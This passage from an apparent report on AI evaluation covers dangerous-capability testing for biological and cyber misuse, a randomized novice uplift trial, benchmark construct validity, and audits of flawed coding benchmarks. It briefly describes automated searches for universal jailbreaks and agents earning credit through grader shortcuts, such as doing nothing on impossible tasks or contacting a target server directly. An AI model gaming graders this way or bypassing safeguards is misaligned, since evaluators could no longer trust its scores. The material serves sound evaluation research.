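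If the model does supply the skill, it has removed one obstacle, but others may remain. The developer can add safeguards as a precaution or investigate further. The main weakness of a pass is that the experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck. A model that can't invent a new biological threat, for instance, might still help with other parts of an attack. An attacker could also combine a model that has good ideas with one that carries them out well, even though each would pass alone. New tools can appear months after release, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin for them or treating the result as valid for a limited time.

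A threat simulation recreates a large part of the attack with harmless stand-ins, so testers don't have to find the bottleneck. They usually compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources. For threats that need no human attacker, they can let the model attack a test network by itself. If the model makes little difference, the developer can argue that the risk is low even if the model knows a great deal. If it makes a large difference, its size helps the developer judge whether the planned safeguards are strong enough.

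The simulation has to resemble the real threat, and the study has to be large enough to detect an increase that matters. The results can overstate the risk because researchers give participants a clear goal, an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They can also understate it, because a determined attacker could spend longer than a study participant learning to get the most from a model. The Forum doubts that testers can run such studies on every model and suggests using them periodically to estimate the risk from current models in general.

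### One model through all three

In this invented example, a company wants to know whether its new model, Juniper, needs special protections against biological misuse. A year ago, the company judged an older model safe without such protections. On 400 biology questions, the older model scores 62% and Juniper scores 71%. The company had decided beforehand to test further if the score rose by more than 5 points, so the relative assessment can't show that Juniper is safe without the protections, but it doesn't show that Juniper is dangerous either.

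The company's advisers believe that novices who attempt the attack usually get stuck because they can't work out why a procedure has failed. The company therefore tests Juniper on 100 troubleshooting questions. Specialists average 40% on them, and the company sets its threshold at 35% to leave a margin. With its refusals removed and a search tool added, Juniper scores 33%.

Juniper's score of 33% is just below the line. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that would fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 25% to 43%, so Juniper could be better than the average specialist. More questions would narrow the interval, but a slightly better search tool might still raise a score of 33% above the line. The company decides it can't claim that Juniper lacks the skill, and goes on to a threat simulation.

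It recruits 200 novices and draws lots to decide which 100 get Juniper as well as the internet. The other 100 get the internet alone. Twelve people with Juniper complete the stand-in task, compared with seven people without it. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 100) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.08

or from −3 to 13 points. The interval includes zero, so the company could truthfully announce that it found no significant effect. However, it had decided in advance that an increase of 10 points would be unacceptable, and the study can't rule that out. At the same success rates, it would have needed about 260 people in each group to bring the upper end of the interval down to 10. Juniper gets the protections, and the company now has to test those.

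To estimate how much harm a 5-point difference could do, the company would also have to know how many people might try and what other obstacles they would face. If 20 people a year tried, and one in ten of those who completed these steps got past the other obstacles, Juniper would add 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or 0.26 at the top of the interval. The estimate is proportional to the number of would-be attackers, which nobody knows precisely. The Forum reports no consensus on how to make such estimates.

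### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site ran a real version of Juniper's last test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on a series of tasks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with language models blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

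The researchers preregistered their main measure, the share of people who completed three core tasks that stand in for the main steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

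The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial did show that novices found the task much harder than specialists had expected, with or without a model. METR reports that some people lowered their estimates of the risk as a result.

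Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with models were more likely than those without to reach each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a very large effect. They chose the analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

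Results from question-and-answer tests had been more alarming. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Models can also help people answer such questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet on tasks done at a computer, and sometimes outperformed experts.

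Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical terms, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and the people who used models were no better than the other group at requesting the right ones. Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

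Some participants may also have used the models badly. For example, two in five never uploaded a picture. But heavier use would not necessarily have closed the gap, since people who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Part of the disagreement may be chance, because the trial's interval includes a substantial benefit.

METR stresses that the trial covers one threat, a novice who wants to do laboratory work. A team of experts designing a new weapon might benefit in other ways, but testing that would be harder because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use at each release. If a trial went badly, a company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controlled, but not on one that people had already downloaded.

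### From results to a release decision

Companies publish thresholds for acting on such evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical, in each of several areas of risk. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so they needed matching safeguards. It judged that none reached High in AI self-improvement.

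In cybersecurity, OpenAI also had to decide whether the models were Critical. Sol and the smaller Terra could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of the code needed to exploit them. OpenAI concluded that they were below Critical because, in testing, they could not complete an attack on a well-defended target without human help. This is close to a bottleneck argument, with the ability to complete an attack as the missing skill. The argument depends on how much help and computing OpenAI gave the models, because a serious attacker would keep trying for as long as the potential gain justified the effort.

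The High rating needed less evidence. By "treating" a model as High, a company can add protections without first proving that the model is dangerous, but harmless users then have to put up with the safeguards. This would have been a reasonable choice for Juniper's developer after the borderline troubleshooting result, and would have saved the cost of a trial.

A release decision also depends on whether the safeguards work. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's protections on many different requests. It also says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The computing figure measures only how hard OpenAI searched. The blocking figure could rise because the safeguards stop more attacks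 or because they stop more harmless work that resembles an attack, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can get in the way of ordinary users. For the release decision, it would be more useful to know how much time and skill the successful attacks took, how much harmful help they produced, and how many legitimate requests the system blocked.

A test's usefulness for a decision also depends on which parts of the system the testers attacked. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, automated attackers adapt over several turns, but the model runs without the additional filters that protect it in use. That test is useful for improving the model's own refusals, but it can't settle whether the whole product is safe enough to release.

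### Testing because the law requires it

A developer that tests to meet a legal duty has to satisfy someone else's standard of evidence. That duty is weaker in the United States than in the EU. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, which companies can choose to join. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply.

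Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter, as the International Network summarises it, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the conditions of the test. Active Site's trial supported this by assigning participants at random and using assessors who didn't know who had used a model. External validity means the result also holds in the real world, and it is the main reason to run a laboratory trial instead of asking the model more questions. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

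These requirements can conflict. Another tester can repeat a multiple-choice benchmark in an afternoon, but its score may be weak evidence of what people could do with the model. Active Site's trial is closer to real conditions, but repeating it would take another eight weeks in a laboratory and 150 new participants. Even automated tests can become impossible to repeat. NFHA's housing test used a language model as its grader, and the group warns that the test would stop working if the provider withdrew that model.

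## Does the test measure what it claims to measure?

A reproducible score may still not reflect the ability in the benchmark's name. For example, a hypothetical benchmark called TripLogic is meant to measure reasoning. It includes the question "Rosa left Lima three days before Peru's independence day and came home nine days later. On what date did she come home?" The grader is a program that accepts only "08-03". A model that miscounts the days has made a reasoning error, but a model can also lose the point without one, because it doesn't know that the holiday falls on 28 July or because it writes "3 August".

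### A problem from psychology

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they tried to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct and described how to defend the claim that a test measures it. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

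We can use more findings to decide between the two. In the imagined case, the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We should expect this pattern from a test of anxiety, but not from a test of ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network. Researchers can validate a test only if the network yields predictions that could turn out false.

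The first standard a test is checked against may be a poor one. People used to judge temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because its readings roughly matched what they felt. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, and physics eventually explained why mercury expands. An expert's impression that a model "reasons well" could similarly serve as a starting point that better measures later correct.

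Samuel Messick later brought the different kinds of validity together. He argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. TripLogic could be a valid measure of how well a model answers holiday questions in a fixed format but an invalid measure of reasoning. A test may cover too little of the construct, or its scores may also depend on something else. This other factor can make the test too hard, as TripLogic's date format does, or too easy, as when a model has seen the questions in training.

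### Gathering the evidence

TripLogic's designers have to define reasoning and then sample questions from everything the definition covers. If their definition includes finding the flaw in an argument or planning around several constraints, 500 questions about dates cover only a small part of it. They can either add other kinds of questions or claim only that the test measures calendar arithmetic.

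If TripLogic measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, compared 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Two of the groups ask models to look up attributes in a list, one of penguins and one of coloured objects, and models' scores on the two had a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement between tests is stronger evidence that they measure the same ability when they differ in every other way. If TripLogic agreed with another benchmark that requires a strict format, both might be measuring how well models follow formatting rules.

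TripLogic scores should also correlate less with scores on tests of other things, such as trivia. This is hard to show for language models, because a model that is good at one task tends to be good at most others. The average correlation between Kearns's 19 groups was 0.64, and still 0.48 after adjusting for model size.

Cronbach and Meehl showed how correlations can put rough limits on validity. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that TripLogic correlates 0.60 with logic puzzles that need no outside knowledge and 0.70 with a trivia quiz. If reasoning and recall are independent, then

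0.60² = 0.36 ≤ share due to reasoning ≤ 1 − 0.70² = 0.51

The lower limit is tentative because TripLogic and the puzzles might overlap in something other than reasoning. The upper limit depends on reasoning and recall being independent, which is doubtful for language models, since larger ones tend to be better at both.

Testers of models can change one demand of a test and run it again on a subject with no memory of the first attempt, which psychologists can seldom do. Suppose a model scores 55% on TripLogic, 70% when the prompt includes a list of holidays, and 82% when the grader also accepts any clear way of writing a date. Then 27 of the 45 points it originally lost had nothing to do with counting days.

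Finally, a model's TripLogic score should predict something outside the test, such as how many mistakes customers find in the model's travel plans. A strong correlation would make the test useful to a travel agency, but it would be weak evidence that TripLogic measures reasoning, because planning a trip also requires knowing facts such as the dates of holidays.

### What the designers of 445 benchmarks did

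In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark designers provide this kind of evidence. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which narrowed the set to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed papers that were off topic, reported no benchmark results or needed audio or video, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

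One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's target ability, tasks, scoring and claims. A second expert sorted the answers into categories, and the first checked the sorting. Two experts also independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so differences of a few percentage points between the results mean little.

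Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. People disagree about what makes a model "harmless", for example, but a designer who states which meaning they chose has at least told readers how to interpret the score.

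Sampling was weaker, with only 17.1% of the benchmarks using any random sampling. In 12.3%, all the questions came from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do harder arithmetic.

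Exact matching, which rejects correct answers that are written differently from the answer key, contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended was available for 53.4%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages describe what designers wrote in their papers. They don't measure how many benchmarks are invalid, since a benchmark with no statistical test in its paper may still have excellent questions. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends before many of today's agent tasks appeared.

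Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies each to TripLogic.

| Recommendation | What TripLogic's designers would do |
| --- | --- |
| Define the ability | Say what "reasoning" includes and leaves out, and score its parts separately |
| Measure only that ability | Test knowledge of holidays and date formats separately, and allow a retry when only the format is wrong |
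| Choose representative tasks | Sample from every kind of reasoning in the definition, and reword some questions to see whether the answers change |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Name any older test that supplied questions, and compare scores on the two |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions secret |
| Compare models statistically | Report the number of questions and the uncertainty of each score |
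| Analyse the errors | Count how many failures are miscounts, unknown holidays or rejected formats |
| Justify the claim | Explain why questions about dates say anything about the reasoning that users need |

Bean and colleagues also tried their advice on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its designers say it is useful for probing informal reasoning, and acknowledge that some of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension. Arithmetic errors can also lower the score, so Bean and colleagues suggest having the model write an expression for the grader to evaluate. They judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning.

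### Separating ability from size

The eight recommendations still leave validity as a matter of judgement. Cronbach and Meehl advised researchers to quantify construct validity, but psychology offers few examples to copy. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed this advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Kearns, who is also the second author of the benchmark review, starts from factor analysis, a method that psychologists use to look for a few abilities behind many scores:

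x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and L records how strongly each score depends on each ability. The last term, e, covers effects specific to one test, such as an odd format. If reasoning tests depend heavily on one ability and trivia tests on another, that is evidence that scores agree among tests meant to measure the same ability and diverge between tests meant to measure different ones.

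The trouble is that language models come in very different sizes. A model with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, tends to do better at almost everything, so factor analysis can mistake size for a general ability. Scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from a model's size or training, have the opposite weakness. The basic ones contain no abilities at all. A more elaborate kind, the observational scaling law, extracts abilities as principal components but has no e, so the quirks of individual tests distort the result. Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model":

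f = w log n + ε

x′ = Lf + e

The number of parameters is n, and w sets how quickly each ability grows with size. The term ε allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. Scores usually rise with size along an S-shaped curve, starting from the score c that guessing would earn, so Kearns first straightens the curve. Apart from a shift and a rescaling for each test, the transformed score is

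x′ = log((x − c) / (1 − x))

The inputs were the sizes of 4,395 models and their scores on 19 groups of BIG-Bench Hard questions, all from a public leaderboard of open models. A comparison with random data suggested looking for five abilities. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the groups shared. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

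Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, but another comparison in the thesis weakens that conclusion. With transformed scores and no information about size, factor analysis gave 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as when size was included. Straightening the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. The factor model without size fitted the data slightly better in absolute terms, while the one with size did better on two indices that weigh fit against complexity.

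To test prediction, Kearns withheld each of the 19 groups of questions in turn, estimated the language models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld group to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The structured capabilities model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error between the two comes from a single group, on sequences of events in time. These results support using several test scores instead of size alone much more strongly than they support choosing Kearns's model over observational scaling laws. Kearns's method also needs each language model's parameter count, which companies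 often keep secret for frontier models.

### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a test question demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Length has its own scale because putting ten easy sums in one exercise makes it harder without requiring more skill. The researchers separately record how hard the answer is to guess.

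GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers then ran 15 models on all the questions. To measure a model's logical reasoning ability, for example, they plotted its success rate against the demand for logical reasoning, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They fitted an S-shaped curve and defined the ability as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

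Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science. Its average accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%, and the researchers calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower it to below 40%. The ability score would stay at 4.3 because the model's success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change. The score also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, unlike the factors that factor analysis finds.

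The ratings also show which abilities benchmarks require. A set of civil service exam questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could reveal little about how far a model's ability extends. On TripLogic, the question about Rosa might rate 2 for quantitative reasoning and 3 for knowledge. A model with an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in knowledge would probably fail it, and the ratings would correctly identify knowledge as the reason.

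For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared it with a version of Llama they trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a predictor based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it answered incorrectly. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages give stronger models more weight.

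| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on the ratings was no better than the trained Llama at distinguishing successes from failures, but its probabilities were more accurate and it took seconds to train instead of 300 hours. Its advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. However, for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the prediction score fell sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks, from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which is probably a bigger problem for today's models. They propose extending the scales upwards, with a second rubric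 for questions that already rate 5 or more.

They also found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, so the predictions don't establish that models have 18 separate abilities. Demand ratings can still be useful. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose smaller sets of questions that cost less to run.

### Is prediction enough?

A sceptic might say that if TripLogic scores predict which model will plan trips well, it doesn't matter whether anyone calls the ability "reasoning". Psychologists had this argument too. Anne Anastasi thought it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the specific outcome it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl disagreed, but accepted that an employer may use a wooden-block test without caring whether workers can arrange blocks. Messick similarly conceded that if a job needs both reading and subject knowledge, a test that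 mixes them is valid for predicting performance in it.

By this standard, a travel agency has no reason to remove the holidays from TripLogic. If its booking system also requires dates in the form 08-03, even the strict grader is useful. The agency needs records showing that scores have predicted good trip plans, and future work that resembles its past work.

Prediction can also be enough for ranking models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, following the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. Someone could therefore trust the old ranking to pick the best image classifier, but not the old score to estimate how many mistakes it would make.

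The sceptic's position is weaker when the situation is new. Cronbach and Meehl point out that counsellors have to forecast how people will behave in situations where nobody has checked the test, so they rely on what they know about anxiety in general. Zhou and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since describing questions by the abilities they demand helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks.

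For some decisions, a benchmark can't be checked against outcomes. There are too few biological attacks to test whether a virology benchmark predicts them, so its use depends on a construct, the skill that attackers need. The EU's AI Act also relies on a construct. As Kearns notes, the Act applies the label "systemic risk" to models with "high impact capabilities" and tells regulators to use benchmarks, among other tools, to identify them.

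A prediction can also stop working once people act on the score. Cronbach and Meehl recall a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork and coaching that improves only the test result. If a developer trained a model to write every date in the format 08-03, its TripLogic score would rise but its trip plans would not improve. Someone who knew only that the score used to predict good plans would have no warning of this, unlike someone who knew that the date format accounted for 12 points.

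The sceptic can answer that these are all still predictions about what happens when the task, the training or the grader changes. That is largely right, and it narrows the disagreement. Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers can adopt a construct but never prove it correct. "Reasoning" is a useful term if it helps researchers make successful predictions that they could not make from past scores alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a claim about such an ability needs a theory of the ability and of how it appears in behaviour, and that how language models "think" is still poorly understood.

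The travel agency can choose a model by its TripLogic score if past scores have predicted good plans. A regulator who sees a score of 55% on the same test can't conclude that the model is bad at reasoning about dates, because it would score 82% if a user supplied a list of holidays and accepted answers written like "3 August".

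## How are good tasks and graders made?

TripLogic's problems with holidays and date formats come from how its designers wrote the questions and the grader. Designers can find many such faults before release by trying each task on people, models and the grader.

### Building a task

Suppose a benchmark of office work includes a task called Double Payment. An agent receives a spreadsheet of 4,000 payments and has to list every invoice the company paid twice.

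The designers first write down the ability they want to test, in this example finding errors in a company's accounts. For test material, they could use a real company's records, pay accountants to write cases, or have a model generate the data. Cheaper material tends to be worse. Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, warns in its evaluation guide that some larger, older datasets contain errors because their makers used crowd workers to build them quickly.

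The prompt has to state every requirement that the grader enforces. For example, two equal payments to a supplier in one week could be a double payment or payment for two deliveries. If the grader counts only repeated invoice numbers as double payments, the prompt should say so. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found 28 faulty tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in 57% of the faulty tasks the instructions and the grader disagreed. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the grader failed any agent that had changed the database file at all, which the instructions didn't forbid. Repairs, mostly to the graders, raised success rates on five tasks from at most 15% to over 50%.

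A prompt can also reveal too much. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they required each prompt to describe any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmers produced it. For example, one old prompt specified which block of which function to edit, while the new version describes only the error that the application should report.

Next, the designers write a reference solution and run it through the grader. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that known-correct solutions to 23 of 50 coding tasks failed this check, in many cases because of faults in the researchers' own grading software. The grader should also reject an empty answer and a few plausible wrong ones. A reference solution tests only whether the grader accepts one correct answer, so designers should also try correct answers that look different. *What Makes Good Data for Training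 Coding Agents?* (2026) describes such an audit of 2,265 coding tasks, in which a model wrote an alternative solution that fitted each task description and ran the hidden tests on it. On 1,091 tasks, the tests rejected a solution that at least one of two model families considered reasonable. Both families considered it reasonable on 963 of those tasks.

People who had no part in writing the task should then attempt it. Dan and colleagues had engineers rewrite flagged prompts. For each rewrite, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote the feature from the new prompt alone. The new prompt was accepted only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

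Designers also run the task on several models and read the transcripts. If agents keep failing a task that looks easy, the task may be impossible. If they succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut. Agents may also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, over half of the failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench ended because the agent ran out of time.

Finally, the designers repair or drop the faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues corrected prompts but didn't loosen a test to match a prompt, because that would change what the benchmark measures. When the tests were at fault, they usually dropped the task. One discarded task was to create a new cache, a store of recent results, but its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours and eliminated 89 of the 731 tasks.

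Repairs need checking too. In the audit of 2,265 tasks, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit without giving away the solution. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models rewrote faulty questions from TruthfulQA. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions.

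Designers who want a hard benchmark often keep only the questions that current models fail, which raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and that a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. The designers keep the 95 sound questions it fails and all 50 faulty ones, because its answers don't match the wrong keys, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%. Dan and colleagues used model failures to help choose 54 candidates for their "Hard" subset, but experts reviewed the candidates and removed three.

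### Solvable for the right reason, and graded correctly

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if the agent has the target ability. The Double Payment task would lack it if the spreadsheet had a column marking the repeated invoices, because an agent could copy that column without checking anything. Outcome validity means that the grader passes all correct work and nothing else. The task would lack it if the grader rejected a correct list because the invoices were in a different order.

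Zhu and colleagues combined these two conditions with standards for reporting results to create the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. They then measured how much some of these faults changed scores, and used the checklist to improve an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites.

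| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38% of the tasks are impossible by design, and an agent passes them by changing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scores 35% |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | Overstates the share of correct programs by 31 points |
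| CVE-Bench | For one kind of attack, the grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | Overstates success by 32.5 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of the 46 tasks | Understates one agent's score by 28 points |

τ-bench includes impossible tasks to test whether an agent refuses when it should. For example, an airline's agent should refuse to change a ticket when the rules don't allow it. But the grader can't distinguish an agent that looked up the rules and refused from one that did nothing. Requiring the agent to also give the correct reason would fix this.

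The pilot runs revealed another fault in CVE-Bench. One kind of attack makes a website contact a forbidden server. Agents were credited with it suspiciously often because they could contact the server themselves, without attacking the website. Success rates fell by 10% once the designers blocked direct access to the server.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Human review before release doesn't guarantee sound tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress and published its findings that February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

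The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict because they required one particular way of writing the solution. One problem, from a code-checking tool called pylint, requires diagrams that show the type of each variable. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

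In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. For example, a problem from the mathematics library sympy describes one missing solution to an equation. The original change fixed that fault and two others, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. A model could score higher, because models solved some of the nearly impossible problems, apparently using details memorised in training. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and the audit gives no error rate for the remaining 362. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

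### The recommended successor

Frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation of it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Ganhotra (2026) dates that publication to July 2026 in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the prompts, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents that could access the code and run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from the prompt, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis.

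The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI based its estimate of about 30% on these counts. The two reviews found the same broad kinds of fault: overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that checked too little. For the categories the agents had flagged, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The engineers more often found several faults in one task. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

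Weak tests are probably the hardest fault to detect from models' attempts, because a pass they wrongly allow looks like any other pass. An overly strict test produces a failed run that someone can investigate. Both reviews also covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find faults in the other 445.

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or dropped 480 (66%). In 247 of these, the main fault was in the grading software or the container. Excluding those leaves 233, or 32% of all tasks, which is closer to OpenAI's figure. The two teams may still disagree about which tasks are faulty. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published no list of its verdicts for either benchmark, so nobody can check them or recalculate old scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the review's results, any hidden requirements and a second score on the cleanest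 tasks.

### Checking only the failures

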